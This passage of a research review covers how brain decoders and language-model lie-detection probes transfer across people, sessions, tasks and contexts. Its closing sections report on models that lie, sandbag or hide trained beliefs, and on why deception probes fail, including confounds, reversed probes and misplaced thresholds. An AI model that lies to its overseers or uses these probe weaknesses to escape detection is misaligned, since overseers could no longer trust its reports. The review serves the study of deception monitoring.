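Using up to 485 paired photographs improved on the pairwise matching by about ten points. Ordinary linear regression on the same pairs reached only 77.2%, no better than a rotation fitted without pairs. Restricting the map can therefore help as much as having paired data.

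The "no alignment" row makes the gain look larger than it is, because it used compressed raw responses while the matched versions used the learned embeddings. Even within one person, the embeddings work much better than the compressed responses for recognising a repeated photograph (82% against 19%), so part of the jump from 0.7% to 78% comes from removing noise.

It is also unclear how much of the common geometry comes from the brains themselves. All eight embeddings came from networks with the same design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated this influence from the similarity between the brains. The eight people also saw photographs from the same large collection. If one person had seen mostly animals and another mostly kitchens, many clusters would have had no true counterpart.

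### Moving a trained decoder

*Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (Jassim, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decoder trained on one person works on another after unpaired matching. For each of the four people who had completed all their sessions, the researchers trained an encoder that receives activity from some patches of cortex during one viewing of a photograph and predicts the encoded activity of hidden patches during another viewing. Noise differs between viewings, so representing it does not improve the encoder's predictions.

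The researchers then froze the encoders and trained a captioning head for each person, which passes the encoded activity to a language model that describes the photograph. To use one person's head on another person's data, they used the matching procedure of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, with a separate rotation for each of 66 patches in visual cortex. They applied the head to the rotated data without retraining it.

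They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human descriptions of the same photograph and gives more credit for unusual ones. The average score was 0.674 when a head was given its own person's data, 0.453 when it was given another person's aligned data, and 0.000 when that data was not aligned. Captions still scored 0.061 when the researchers broke the link between scans and photographs, which makes 0.061 a fairer baseline than zero. Relative to that baseline, alignment preserved about 64% of the within-subject performance. The unaligned captions scored below the baseline, presumably because the head received inputs unlike any in its training.

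Image reconstruction transferred better. On the same kind of two-way test as MindEye2's, accuracy was 92.9% within a person, 85.2% across people with alignment and 52.1% across people without it.

Caption scores for the 12 ordered pairs of people ranged from 0.312, for person 2's data with person 5's head, to 0.570, for person 5's data with person 2's head. On average, the people whose data were easiest to caption with their own head were also easiest with someone else's, so recording quality probably explains much of the spread.

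Unpaired matching doesn't reduce scanner time. Each person in this study spent about 40 hours in the scanner and saw 9,000 unshared photographs three times each. MindEye2 needs only one hour of data from the new person, but it requires a record of every photograph they saw. None of these studies adapts a decoder with both little scanner time and no such record.

The six studies are also not independent replications, because they all use the same eight people, the same scanner and the same kind of photograph. Jassim and colleagues leave open whether their alignment works across datasets or on data without repetitions. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues caution that noisier recordings, smaller datasets or higher-level tasks may not align as well.

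### Language decoding and mental privacy

In language decoding, a conclusion about privacy can depend on the alignment method. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a model for each person that predicts the brain's response to a sequence of words. To decode a new recording, the decoder uses a language model to propose continuations of the text and keeps those whose predicted responses best match the recorded ones. The output often conveyed the gist of a story, but seldom its exact words.

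The researchers also tested whether a decoder could work on a person who had not cooperated in its training. They trained decoders on other people's recordings, which they matched to the new person by anatomical alignment, but these performed barely above chance. The researchers concluded that a decoder needs the person's cooperation, which they presented as reassuring for mental privacy, though they warned that later methods might remove this requirement.

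The failure was weak evidence for that conclusion, because decoders trained on a person's own data worked, so the recordings contained the information, and anatomical alignment is known to lose fine patterns. Tang and Huth tried functional alignment in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, published in 2025. They trained decoders on reference participants who had listened to about 10 hours of stories. Each new participant spent about 70 minutes either listening to stories or watching silent animated films, and the researchers fitted a map between the brains using the new and reference participants' responses to the same material.

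The transferred decoders then produced text related in meaning to a story that the researchers hadn't used for training, even when they had fitted the map only on silent films. The output was less accurate than it was for the reference participants, but the new person had to provide only a little over an hour of data, which need not involve any language, instead of 16 hours of listening. The motive was partly medical. People who can't speak often have trouble understanding language too, and those who do couldn't provide hours of responses to stories.

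The new participants had to lie still and attend to the films, so the method still needs some cooperation. A person can also resist during decoding. Scotti and colleagues, citing the 2023 study, note that small head movements or unrelated thoughts easily defeat fMRI decoding. These defences require the person to know about the scan and to act. The 2023 result had suggested a stronger protection that would have required no effort, because one person's decoder was useless on another.

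## Failures across sessions, tasks and stimuli

A decoder can also fail on the person who supplied its training data, for example when that person returns to the scanner a month later, does a different task or looks at a different kind of picture. Simple arithmetic on the recordings repairs some of these failures. In others, the decoder had relied on something specific to its training setting.

### From one session to the next

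People never lie in the scanner in exactly the same position twice. A voxel is a fixed box in the scanner, so after a small displacement it contains slightly different tissue. In the earlier calculation for shifted maps, a 1 mm displacement lowers accuracy only from 97.7% to 96.8% for a pattern that repeats every 16 mm, while a 4 mm displacement ruins it. A skull moves as a rigid object, so software can estimate the displacement from the images as three shifts and three rotations and undo most of its effect, but no correction this simple exists between two people.

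The recorded signal also changes in level and strength. The toy decoder with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and a threshold of 1 gave a face a score of 2 and a house a score of 0. If the signals in a new session are only 40% as strong, the face scores 0.8 and the decoder labels both "house".

The usual remedy is to standardize each session by subtracting each voxel's mean over the session and dividing by its standard deviation. This needs no labels, and it undoes any change that adds a constant to a voxel's signal or multiplies it by a positive constant, even if the constants differ between voxels. It can't undo the effect of a displaced head, which mixes the signals of neighbouring voxels, because it treats each voxel separately.

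The brain's responses change slowly over time, even when the head stays in place and the scanner is stable. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, measured this in the first 30 sessions of all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each voxel and session, they fitted a model that predicts the response to a photograph from the orientation and fineness of its edges, then tested it on every other session. Predictions got worse as the number of sessions between training and test increased. The trend was weak (a correlation of −0.17) but significant in every participant. Predictions for the adjacent session did not get significantly worse over the year, so noisier recordings don't explain the decline.

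The trend appeared when they scored the predictions by error size, but not when they used correlation, which ignores the mean and scale of a voxel's responses. Equalizing each voxel's variance across sessions did not remove the trend, but subtracting each voxel's session mean did. The drift was therefore mainly a change in each voxel's baseline.

Like the raised third voxel in the toy example, a baseline change moves all of a linear decoder's scores by the same amount, so only the threshold is wrong. It also leaves the difference between any two patterns unchanged, which fits another of Roth and Merriam's results. The pattern for any single photograph became less like its earlier versions over the sessions, but the dissimilarities between photographs stayed the same. (They computed these patterns from the fitted models, since participants saw each photograph at most three times.)

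This may not hold for finer measurements. A voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so changes that occur independently in single cells tend to cancel out. Studies of mouse visual cortex have found that the tuning of individual neurons also drifts, and subtracting a mean can't correct that.

The cause of the drift is unknown. Roth and Merriam consider learning, falling arousal as participants got used to the scanner, and random change in the neurons. Participants may also have looked at the photographs differently over time, but the eye-tracking data were too poor to check. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) makes this gaze explanation more plausible. The study tracked the eyes of 14 adults over six sessions in two to four weeks, and each person's gaze patterns were less similar when the sessions were further apart. But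 those participants could look wherever they liked, whereas the ones in the scanner were told to fixate the centre.

Standardization can also introduce errors when sessions contain different mixtures of conditions. In the two-voxel example, faces evoke (1, 0) and houses (−1, 0), and the decoder is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose nothing drifts, but 90% of the pictures in the new session are faces. The session mean is then (0.8, 0), and subtracting it moves faces to (0.2, 0) and houses to (−1.8, 0). The decoder classifies only 66% of the faces correctly, and its overall accuracy falls to 69%. The problem is worst for rare states, because a session in which the state never occurs has a different mean from one in which it does.

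### Training in one task and testing in another

Researchers often change the task on purpose, and *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) discusses what these tests can show. For example, researchers might train a decoder to tell apples from bananas when people see them, then test it when people touch them. If it succeeds, the natural conclusion is that the brain region has a shared code, meaning that the same pattern distinguishes the two fruits by sight and by touch.

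A decoder's success across sight and touch doesn't prove that the brain represents the objects the same way in both, because something else may distinguish the objects in both conditions. If apples attract more attention than bananas both by sight and by touch, the decoder can succeed by detecting attention. Using more than two objects that differ in several ways makes such an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

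A failure to transfer is even harder to interpret. The region may have no shared code, only separate populations of neurons for sight and touch intermingled in the same voxels. It may also have a shared code that the analysis missed. Researchers often keep only the voxels that best separate the objects in the training condition, and these may not be the voxels that respond similarly in both conditions. A penalty on the decoder's weights can have a similar effect by giving little weight to voxels that are useful in both conditions but aren't the best in either.

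Kaplan and colleagues review a case in which a later study found transfer where an earlier one had not. In 2008 Dinstein and colleagues used activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, to decode which rock-paper-scissors move a person was making or watching. Decoders worked within each condition but did not transfer between them, which suggested separate codes. Two years later Oosterhof and colleagues found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same area, using a method that grouped voxels along the cortical surface. Kaplan and colleagues think this better choice of voxels may explain the difference. A later study by Oosterhof's group found that the transfer worked only for actions filmed from the actor's own viewpoint.

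### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Decoders may transfer between two conditions in only one direction. Oosterhof and colleagues found that decoders transferred from imagined to performed actions but not the reverse. Eger and colleagues found that number decoders transferred from written digits to groups of dots but not from dots to digits. They took this as support for a theory in which digits use a subset of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots.

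A simpler explanation for asymmetric transfer is that one condition is noisier than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated a region of 900 voxels with identical true patterns in both conditions and varied only the noise. With equal noise, transfer was equally good in both directions. With unequal noise, it was better from the noisier condition to the cleaner one, by more than 10% in the most unequal cases.

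This is surprising at first, since clean data should make a better decoder. They do, but the noise in the test data matters more. Take a simple decoder whose weights are the difference between the average training patterns of the two objects. Let D be the squared distance between the true patterns, N the number of voxels, n the number of training trials per object, and σ the standard deviation of each voxel's noise. Then, roughly,

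accuracy ≈ Φ( D / (2σ_test √(D + 2Nσ_train²/n)) )

Training noise enters only through the term that n divides, because the decoder averages over the training trials. Test noise multiplies the whole denominator, because the decoder has to judge each test trial on its own. With D = 4, 50 voxels and 50 trials per object, and noise of 0.5 in the clean condition and 2 in the noisy one, the formula gives:

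| | Tested on clean data | Tested on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 97% | 68% |
| Trained on noisy data | 88% | 61% |

Accuracy differs by 20 points between the two directions of transfer, although the code is identical. In the table, a decoder can also do much better in the other condition (88%) than in its own (61%). Kaplan and colleagues suggest treating the best within-condition accuracy, here 97%, as a soft ceiling for transfer. Comparing 88% with 61% would make transfer look impossibly good, and comparing 68% with 97% would wrongly suggest that the code only partly transfers.

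Imagined actions probably evoke weaker patterns than performed ones, so noise could explain the result of Oosterhof and colleagues, but it doesn't explain every case. Kaplan and colleagues cite a study of Portuguese speakers who had learned English late, in which a decoder of object names did slightly better when trained on Portuguese and tested on English than the other way around. If the native language evokes cleaner patterns, the simulations predict the opposite.

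Eger and colleagues' explanation could also account for an asymmetry. Suppose the voxels that are informative for digits are a subset of those that are informative for dots. A decoder trained on digits then relies on voxels that also work for dots, but a decoder trained on dots also puts weight on voxels that contribute only noise when it reads digits. In the simulations, this kind of overlap produced an asymmetry even with the same noise in both conditions. An asymmetry alone therefore can't distinguish a subset from a difference in noise, and researchers need to report accuracy in both transfer directions and within each condition.

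### Chosen and instructed intentions

Most experiments on intentions either tell people what to do or let them choose. A decoder trained on one kind of trial would be of little use for reading hidden intentions if it failed on the other. In *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions*, Wisniewski, Goschke and Haynes tested whether decoders transfer between the two. They had 31 people prepare to add or subtract two numbers. A symbol specified the task in half of the 240 trials and left the choice to the participant in the other half. The numbers appeared after a delay of 2 to 10 seconds, and the researchers decoded the intention from brain activity during that delay. The answer options changed places from trial to trial, so participants couldn't prepare a particular button press.

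Subtraction took slightly longer than addition (978 against 942 milliseconds). This confound can produce a false success, because a decoder that had learned how hard the coming task was would transfer between chosen and instructed trials as well as one that had learned the intention. The researchers therefore modelled reaction time separately when they estimated the response patterns. With this correction, they did not detect the intention in the medial prefrontal cortex, where the 2007 study of hidden intentions had found it. Difficulty may have contributed to the 2007 result, although that experiment also differed in having no instructed trials.

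The decoders transferred between chosen and instructed intentions. In a whole-brain search, this transfer passed the statistical threshold only in the ventral premotor cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus. A more sensitive test, which averaged accuracy over regions defined from the other participants' data, also showed transfer in the left lateral prefrontal cortex and the left inferior parietal cortex.

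Accuracy was lower than in the ordinary analysis, except in the premotor cortex. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest this may be because the decoder learned from only half the trials, either the chosen or the instructed ones, or because only some of the voxels use the same code for both. Their comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the ordinary decoder learned from both kinds of trial. A decoder trained and tested on chosen trials alone would have been a fairer baseline.

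Uithol and colleagues' decoders fell to chance when the scene changed from breakfast to supermarket, but intentions did transfer between different reasons for acting. For the change of scene, they report weak to moderate statistical evidence that the regions held no common information. The two studies are compatible, because adding two numbers is the same operation whoever chose it, while opening something at the breakfast table and opening something in a supermarket may be different intentions with the same label. Accuracies within a scene were also at most 56.2%, so even a small loss would have been enough to hide a shared code. Wisniewski (2018) reviews this question in *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action* and describes the results to date as mixed.

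### Affect across the senses

The meta-analysis *Involvement of Sensory Regions in Affective Experience* shows why affect, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, is difficult to decode. Affective pictures, sounds and touches each increased activity in the early sensory cortex for that sense, and a classifier could tell from brain activity which sense had evoked the feeling. A decoder trained only on pleasant and unpleasant pictures may therefore rely on visual cortex and fail on sounds, even if another region represents pleasantness the same way for both.

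Some regions do seem to have such a code. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study by Peelen and colleagues in which faces, body postures and voices that expressed the same emotion evoked similar patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. In the 2026 study *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, people tracked changes in emotion that were shown by faces or described in language. For both faces and language, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex depended on the direction of the change in a two-dimensional space of pleasantness and arousal. Both studies concern the perception of emotion in others, which need not involve feeling it.

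*Fear in the mind's eye* tested learned fear with decoders that distinguished a threatening cue from a safe one in the right anterior insula. People learned the threat by seeing the cues in one phase and by imagining them in another. A decoder trained on the imagined cues worked on the seen ones (p < 0.001), and one trained on the seen cues worked on the imagined ones (p = 0.018). The evidence was stronger for transfer from imagined to seen cues, which is the direction the noise account would predict if imagined cues evoke noisier patterns.

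In a third test, people viewed the same cues after learning the threat through imagination, and the decoder trained on the imagined cues could not reliably classify these trials (p = 0.093). Either the fear hadn't fully transferred from the imagined cue to the seen one, or the test was too weak to detect the transfer. The successful tests are ambiguous too, because a threat attracts attention whether people see it or imagine it.

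### Image decoders on a second dataset

Decoders that reconstruct photographs can in principle produce any picture, rather than only choosing from a fixed list of labels. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), from Yukiyasu Kamitani's group in Kyoto, tested this on two decoders that had worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both use a regression to predict CLIP features from brain activity, then pass those features to an image generator.

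The researchers retrained both decoders on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures show different categories from its training pictures. The reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the pictures much less than before. When participants had seen a simple geometric shape, the decoders produced a photographic image. An older, simpler method from Kamitani's group gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so the Deeprecon recordings contained enough information to reconstruct the pictures.

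The stimuli explain this. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the captions of the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset and found only about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word, such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, so a decoder could do well by recognising the cluster and having the generator produce a plausible picture of it.

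To test this without changing the dataset, they removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and decoded the skiing photographs. They trained a control decoder on the same number of photographs, including the skiing ones. Without the cluster, the decoder's accuracy at identifying the right cluster was often 0%, compared with 2.5% by chance, because its predictions fell into clusters that were in the training data.

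A short piece of algebra shows why. Ridge regression predicts the features **y** of a new picture as a weighted sum of the features of the training pictures:

**ŷ** = m₁**y**₁ + m₂**y**₂ + … + m_N **y**_N

Brain activity determines the weights m, but the prediction can't contain anything that the training features lack. Suppose the features measure how much a picture shows animals, vehicles and food, and the training set contains only animals (1, 0, 0) and vehicles (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has a zero for food, even if the person is looking at a pizza and their brain activity clearly reflects it. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, decoders could predict unseen clusters once the training set was diverse enough.

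Common scores can hide the problem. With the cluster removed, the decoders often still beat chance at matching a prediction to the right photograph against one alternative, because a skier decoded as a surfer is still closer to a skier than to a pizza. MindEye2 scored 93.0% on this kind of test, which doesn't show that it can reconstruct unfamiliar kinds of picture. In a stricter test, the predicted features had to be closer to the right photograph than to any of the 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features almost never were.

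Showing only the best attempts also makes reconstructions look more accurate than they are. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each photograph and presented the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so that they contained no information about the photographs, selected pictures the same way, and still got convincing examples.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested only two decoders, but warn that others evaluated on this dataset alone may have the same weakness. These include the decoders that MindEye2 and its successors adapted to new people. The methods that match brains without shared photographs also start from clusters of the dataset's pictures, so they may depend on the same structure.

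### The context of an alignment map

Alignment maps can also depend on the stimuli used to fit them. In the *Raiders of the Lost Ark* study by Haxby and colleagues, rotations fitted on still pictures transferred poorly to the film. The table gives the share of film segments identified with each kind of rotation.

| Group | Rotation fitted on still pictures | Rotation fitted on the film |
|---|---|---|
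| Princeton (seven kinds of face and object) | 17.6% | 65.8% |
| Dartmouth (six animal species) | 28.3% | 74.9% |

Anatomical alignment alone had identified 32.0% of segments across all 21 people, so the still-picture rotations seem to have been worse than no functional alignment. However, the 32.0% pools both groups and isn't an exact baseline for either.

As in the earlier case with faces and houses as the only stimuli, the fit determines the rotation only in the directions that the stimuli excite. To see how much this leaves open, suppose that each brain region has d voxels and that B's responses are an exact rotation of A's. The paired responses span only k dimensions, so every response used in the fit is a combination of k basic patterns. The matrix C = X_BᵀX_A then has k non-zero singular values, and the other d − k are zero. Split the columns of U and V accordingly, with U₁ and V₁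 for the first k and U₂ and V₂ for the rest. For any orthogonal matrix Q of size d − k, the rotation

R = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂QV₂ᵀ

fits equally well. The columns of U₂ are at right angles to every response that B gave, so X_B U₂ = 0 and the second term disappears from X_B R.

With 500 voxels per hemisphere and seven kinds of picture, k is about 7. A rotation in 500 dimensions has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 degrees of freedom, of which 493 × 492 / 2 = 121,278, or 97%, belong to Q. Noise makes the singular values that would otherwise be zero slightly positive, so the fitting procedure still returns a single rotation, but in the unseen dimensions that rotation mostly reflects noise.

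Suppose A and B have identical two-dimensional responses, with faces at (1, 0), houses at (−1, 0), indoor scenes at (0, 1) and outdoor scenes at (0, −1). If the researchers fit the map on faces and houses alone, k is 1 and Q is a single number, either +1 or −1. Both possible maps leave the first axis unchanged, but one of them flips the second. A's face decoder is right 97.7% of the time on B with either map. A's decoder for indoor scenes is right 97.7% of the time with one map and 2.3% with the other. The researchers can't tell from the alignment data which map they have, but they could find out with a few labeled scenes from B.

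With many unseen dimensions, a few labels are no longer enough, because Q can send an unseen direction almost anywhere. If 493 dimensions are unseen, A's decoder scores around 54% or 46%, by the earlier 1/√N rule for random directions. Scores this close to chance make it look as if B's brain lacks the information, although it contains all of it.

Film segments fall between these extremes. The map correctly aligns the part of a segment's response that lies in the dimensions that faces and objects excite, but sends the rest in arbitrary directions. If the aligned part makes up a share f of the response's squared length, the mapped response correlates with other people's at only about f, even without noise.

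The misaligned dimensions also make decoding worse. When Haxby and colleagues rotated each person's data using responses to the film, but kept only the few dimensions that best described the still pictures, they identified about 50% of film segments. When they fitted the rotation on the pictures and kept all dimensions, they identified 18% to 28%. The film rotation probably also gave a better estimate of the dimensions the pictures cover, but the size of the gap suggests that the misaligned dimensions added noise that obscured the aligned ones.

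Fitting on a narrow context is not a disadvantage when the test stays within that context. Rotations fitted on the animal pictures identified animal species better than rotations fitted on the film (76.2% against 68.0%), because the pictures sampled the few relevant dimensions more often. For faces and objects, the narrow and film-based fits did about equally well.

Researchers can estimate f for new data before they trust an aligned decoder. They project the new responses onto the dimensions that the alignment stimuli excited and measure the fraction of squared length that remains, which requires no labels. Noise spreads over all dimensions and lowers this fraction, so the fair comparison is with a fresh recording of the alignment stimuli. If the fraction is much lower for the new responses than for that recording, most of the decoder's input has an arbitrary orientation.

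## Language-model probes in new contexts

Some brain decoders transfer between tasks only because attention or difficulty correlates with the label. Deception probes in language models are even more prone to this problem, because researchers usually have to prompt a model to lie before they can record it lying, and the prompt also affects the activations.

### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

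Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the most widely used recipe in 2025. It needs only a list of simple facts, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it as follows:

1. Write a statement into the model's reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Do this twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
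2. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. This leaves out the words that decide whether the statement is true.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from each token's activations which instruction the model had received.

The probe scores a new reply by averaging over its tokens. Both training copies of a statement contain the same words, so the topic doesn't predict the label. Only the instruction differs, and the probe learns whatever the instruction changes. This may be an intention to deceive, but the deceptive instruction also makes the model play an unusual character, and the training data don't separate the two.

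Early results were good, with AUROCs above 0.96 on cases where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer and the facts each explained less than 3%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect intent rather than content. The result is equally consistent with a probe that detects the character in the instruction. Their baseline probe, trained with the standard instructions, flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the Boeing 737 MAX, which the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. They suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls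 for a lie.

### One template for every lie

In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), probes seemed to transfer perfectly across topics. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, for true and false answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on one topic separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000, for all six pairings of training and test topic.

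Every lie, however, followed a request to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1.000 in all six tests. Testing the probe on new subjects doesn't rule this out, because every subject uses the same prompt template. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned the template.

Nyoma then elicited lies with a second format, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other reached a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family, so some of the signal doesn't depend on the wording of one template. For this test, Nyoma represented activations by their similarity to 48 reference prompts, which may account for part of the drop from 1.000. Both formats are games that permit false statements, so a probe could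 transfer by detecting the game instead of the lie.

### How a correlate can reverse a probe

A two-coordinate example shows how badly such a probe can do elsewhere. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. Another is +2 when the prompt uses the fiction template and −2 when it doesn't. Both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data every lie uses the template and no honest answer does, so the best linear probe has weights (1, 2). For two bell curves of equal width σ whose means are Δ apart, the AUROC is Φ(Δ / (σ√2)). This gives:

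| Test data | Probe with weights (1, 2) | Probe that reads only the lie coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Only lies use the template, as in training | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Everything uses the template | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Only honest answers use the template | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The flawed probe looks better than the sound one until the template no longer correlates with the label. The last row matters for interpreting published results because an AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe responds strongly to something whose relation to lying has reversed.

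*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines an extreme case of transfer failure. When a model follows instructions to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the prescribed answer, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe have identical training labels and are the same probe. When the instructions prescribe false answers, the two sets of labels are exact opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. At the final layer, truth probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near 0 on deceptive ones. Probes trained on a mixture of both reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, and the first probes failed because their training labels did not distinguish it from the prescribed answer.

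Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published linear probes for such correlates. They had three models answer questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which gave 8,916 checked responses. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false statements. The probes did worst when the true and the false answer both appeared under the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label.

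Three further tests set truth against a suspected correlate:

- **Probability.** Worked examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Obedience.** The model must answer in square brackets, and the correct answer appears in round ones.

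Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three and did best overall. It was trained on elementary facts plus answers that conflict with an instruction, which breaks the link between truth and obedience.

### Failures across kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) showed the problem on a larger scale. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs performed near chance at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

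Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of these datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained a logistic probe on lies from other sources and read it a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model. For comparison, they trained a new probe on half of each test dataset, using the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?". The table gives AUROCs.

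| Lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it is not, such as a human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations usually contain the information a probe needs to detect lies. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help, since a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any dataset.

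Moustafa and colleagues take the scores of 0.13 and 0.14 to mean that the model represents denied knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. The wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined the same dataset for Llama 3.3 70B. Of its 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest responses do. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Some random directions in activation space score as high as 0.926. Any probe that responds to "I don't know" will therefore score very high or very low on this dataset, depending on whether such replies raise or lower its output.

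The choice of layer can reverse a probe's ranking. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes with the benchmark's own recipe and got an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) also found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, and that they emerge earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning. Although Al Zami and colleagues' layer-40 probe ranked lies well, it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which was wrong for this dataset.

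Natarajan and colleagues found a similar spread on ten datasets of deception. Their baseline probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 and ranged from 0.374, on lies told under pressure, to 0.984, on a game in which the prompt asks for lies. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, each with instructions about a specific kind of deception such as concealment or bluffing, raised it to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they chose each probe by its score on the test data. In a fairer check, they generated scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, and the probe written for a given kind beat the baseline on 12 of them.

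Lies that a model tells without instruction are harder to detect than instructed ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe trained on spontaneous lies was 97% to 98% accurate on instructed lies from layer 30 onwards. A probe trained on instructed lies and reading the end of the prompt was at chance on spontaneous lies at layers 20 and 25 and reached 87% at layer 35. The two probes read different tokens, so the comparison is rough. The noise account of cross-classification in brains would predict this asymmetry, since instructed lies were also easier to classify within their own setting (100% accuracy, against about 92% for spontaneous lies).

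### Models that believe the opposite of what they say

These tests assume that the model knows the truth when it states a falsehood. That is doubtful for many model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular bad behaviour so that researchers can study it. Like the model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice, they may have learned only to give a particular response. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms in *Did you lie?* and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

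The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained 13 organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each acts on a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and denies it when asked. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some of the beliefs indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.6 organisms acted on the trained gender in 78% of such cases.

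Their comparison set was ordinary prompted lies about trivia, elicited with 64 prompts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. They retrained every detector for each organism, so the probes weren't out of date.

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Organisms: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Organisms: AUROC |
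|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe was nearly useless at its threshold, but it ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, an AUROC of 0.75. If the scores for lies and honest answers formed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. So the collapse came partly from a badly placed threshold and partly from a weaker signal. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the threshold code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

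A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected cases whose reasoning revealed the belief. To find out why the probes failed, they also used a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) to make ordinary models play the gender organisms. The instruction-pair probe stayed near chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even when the belief had not been trained into the model. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training the belief into the model had weakened this probe.

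### Long prompts and conversations

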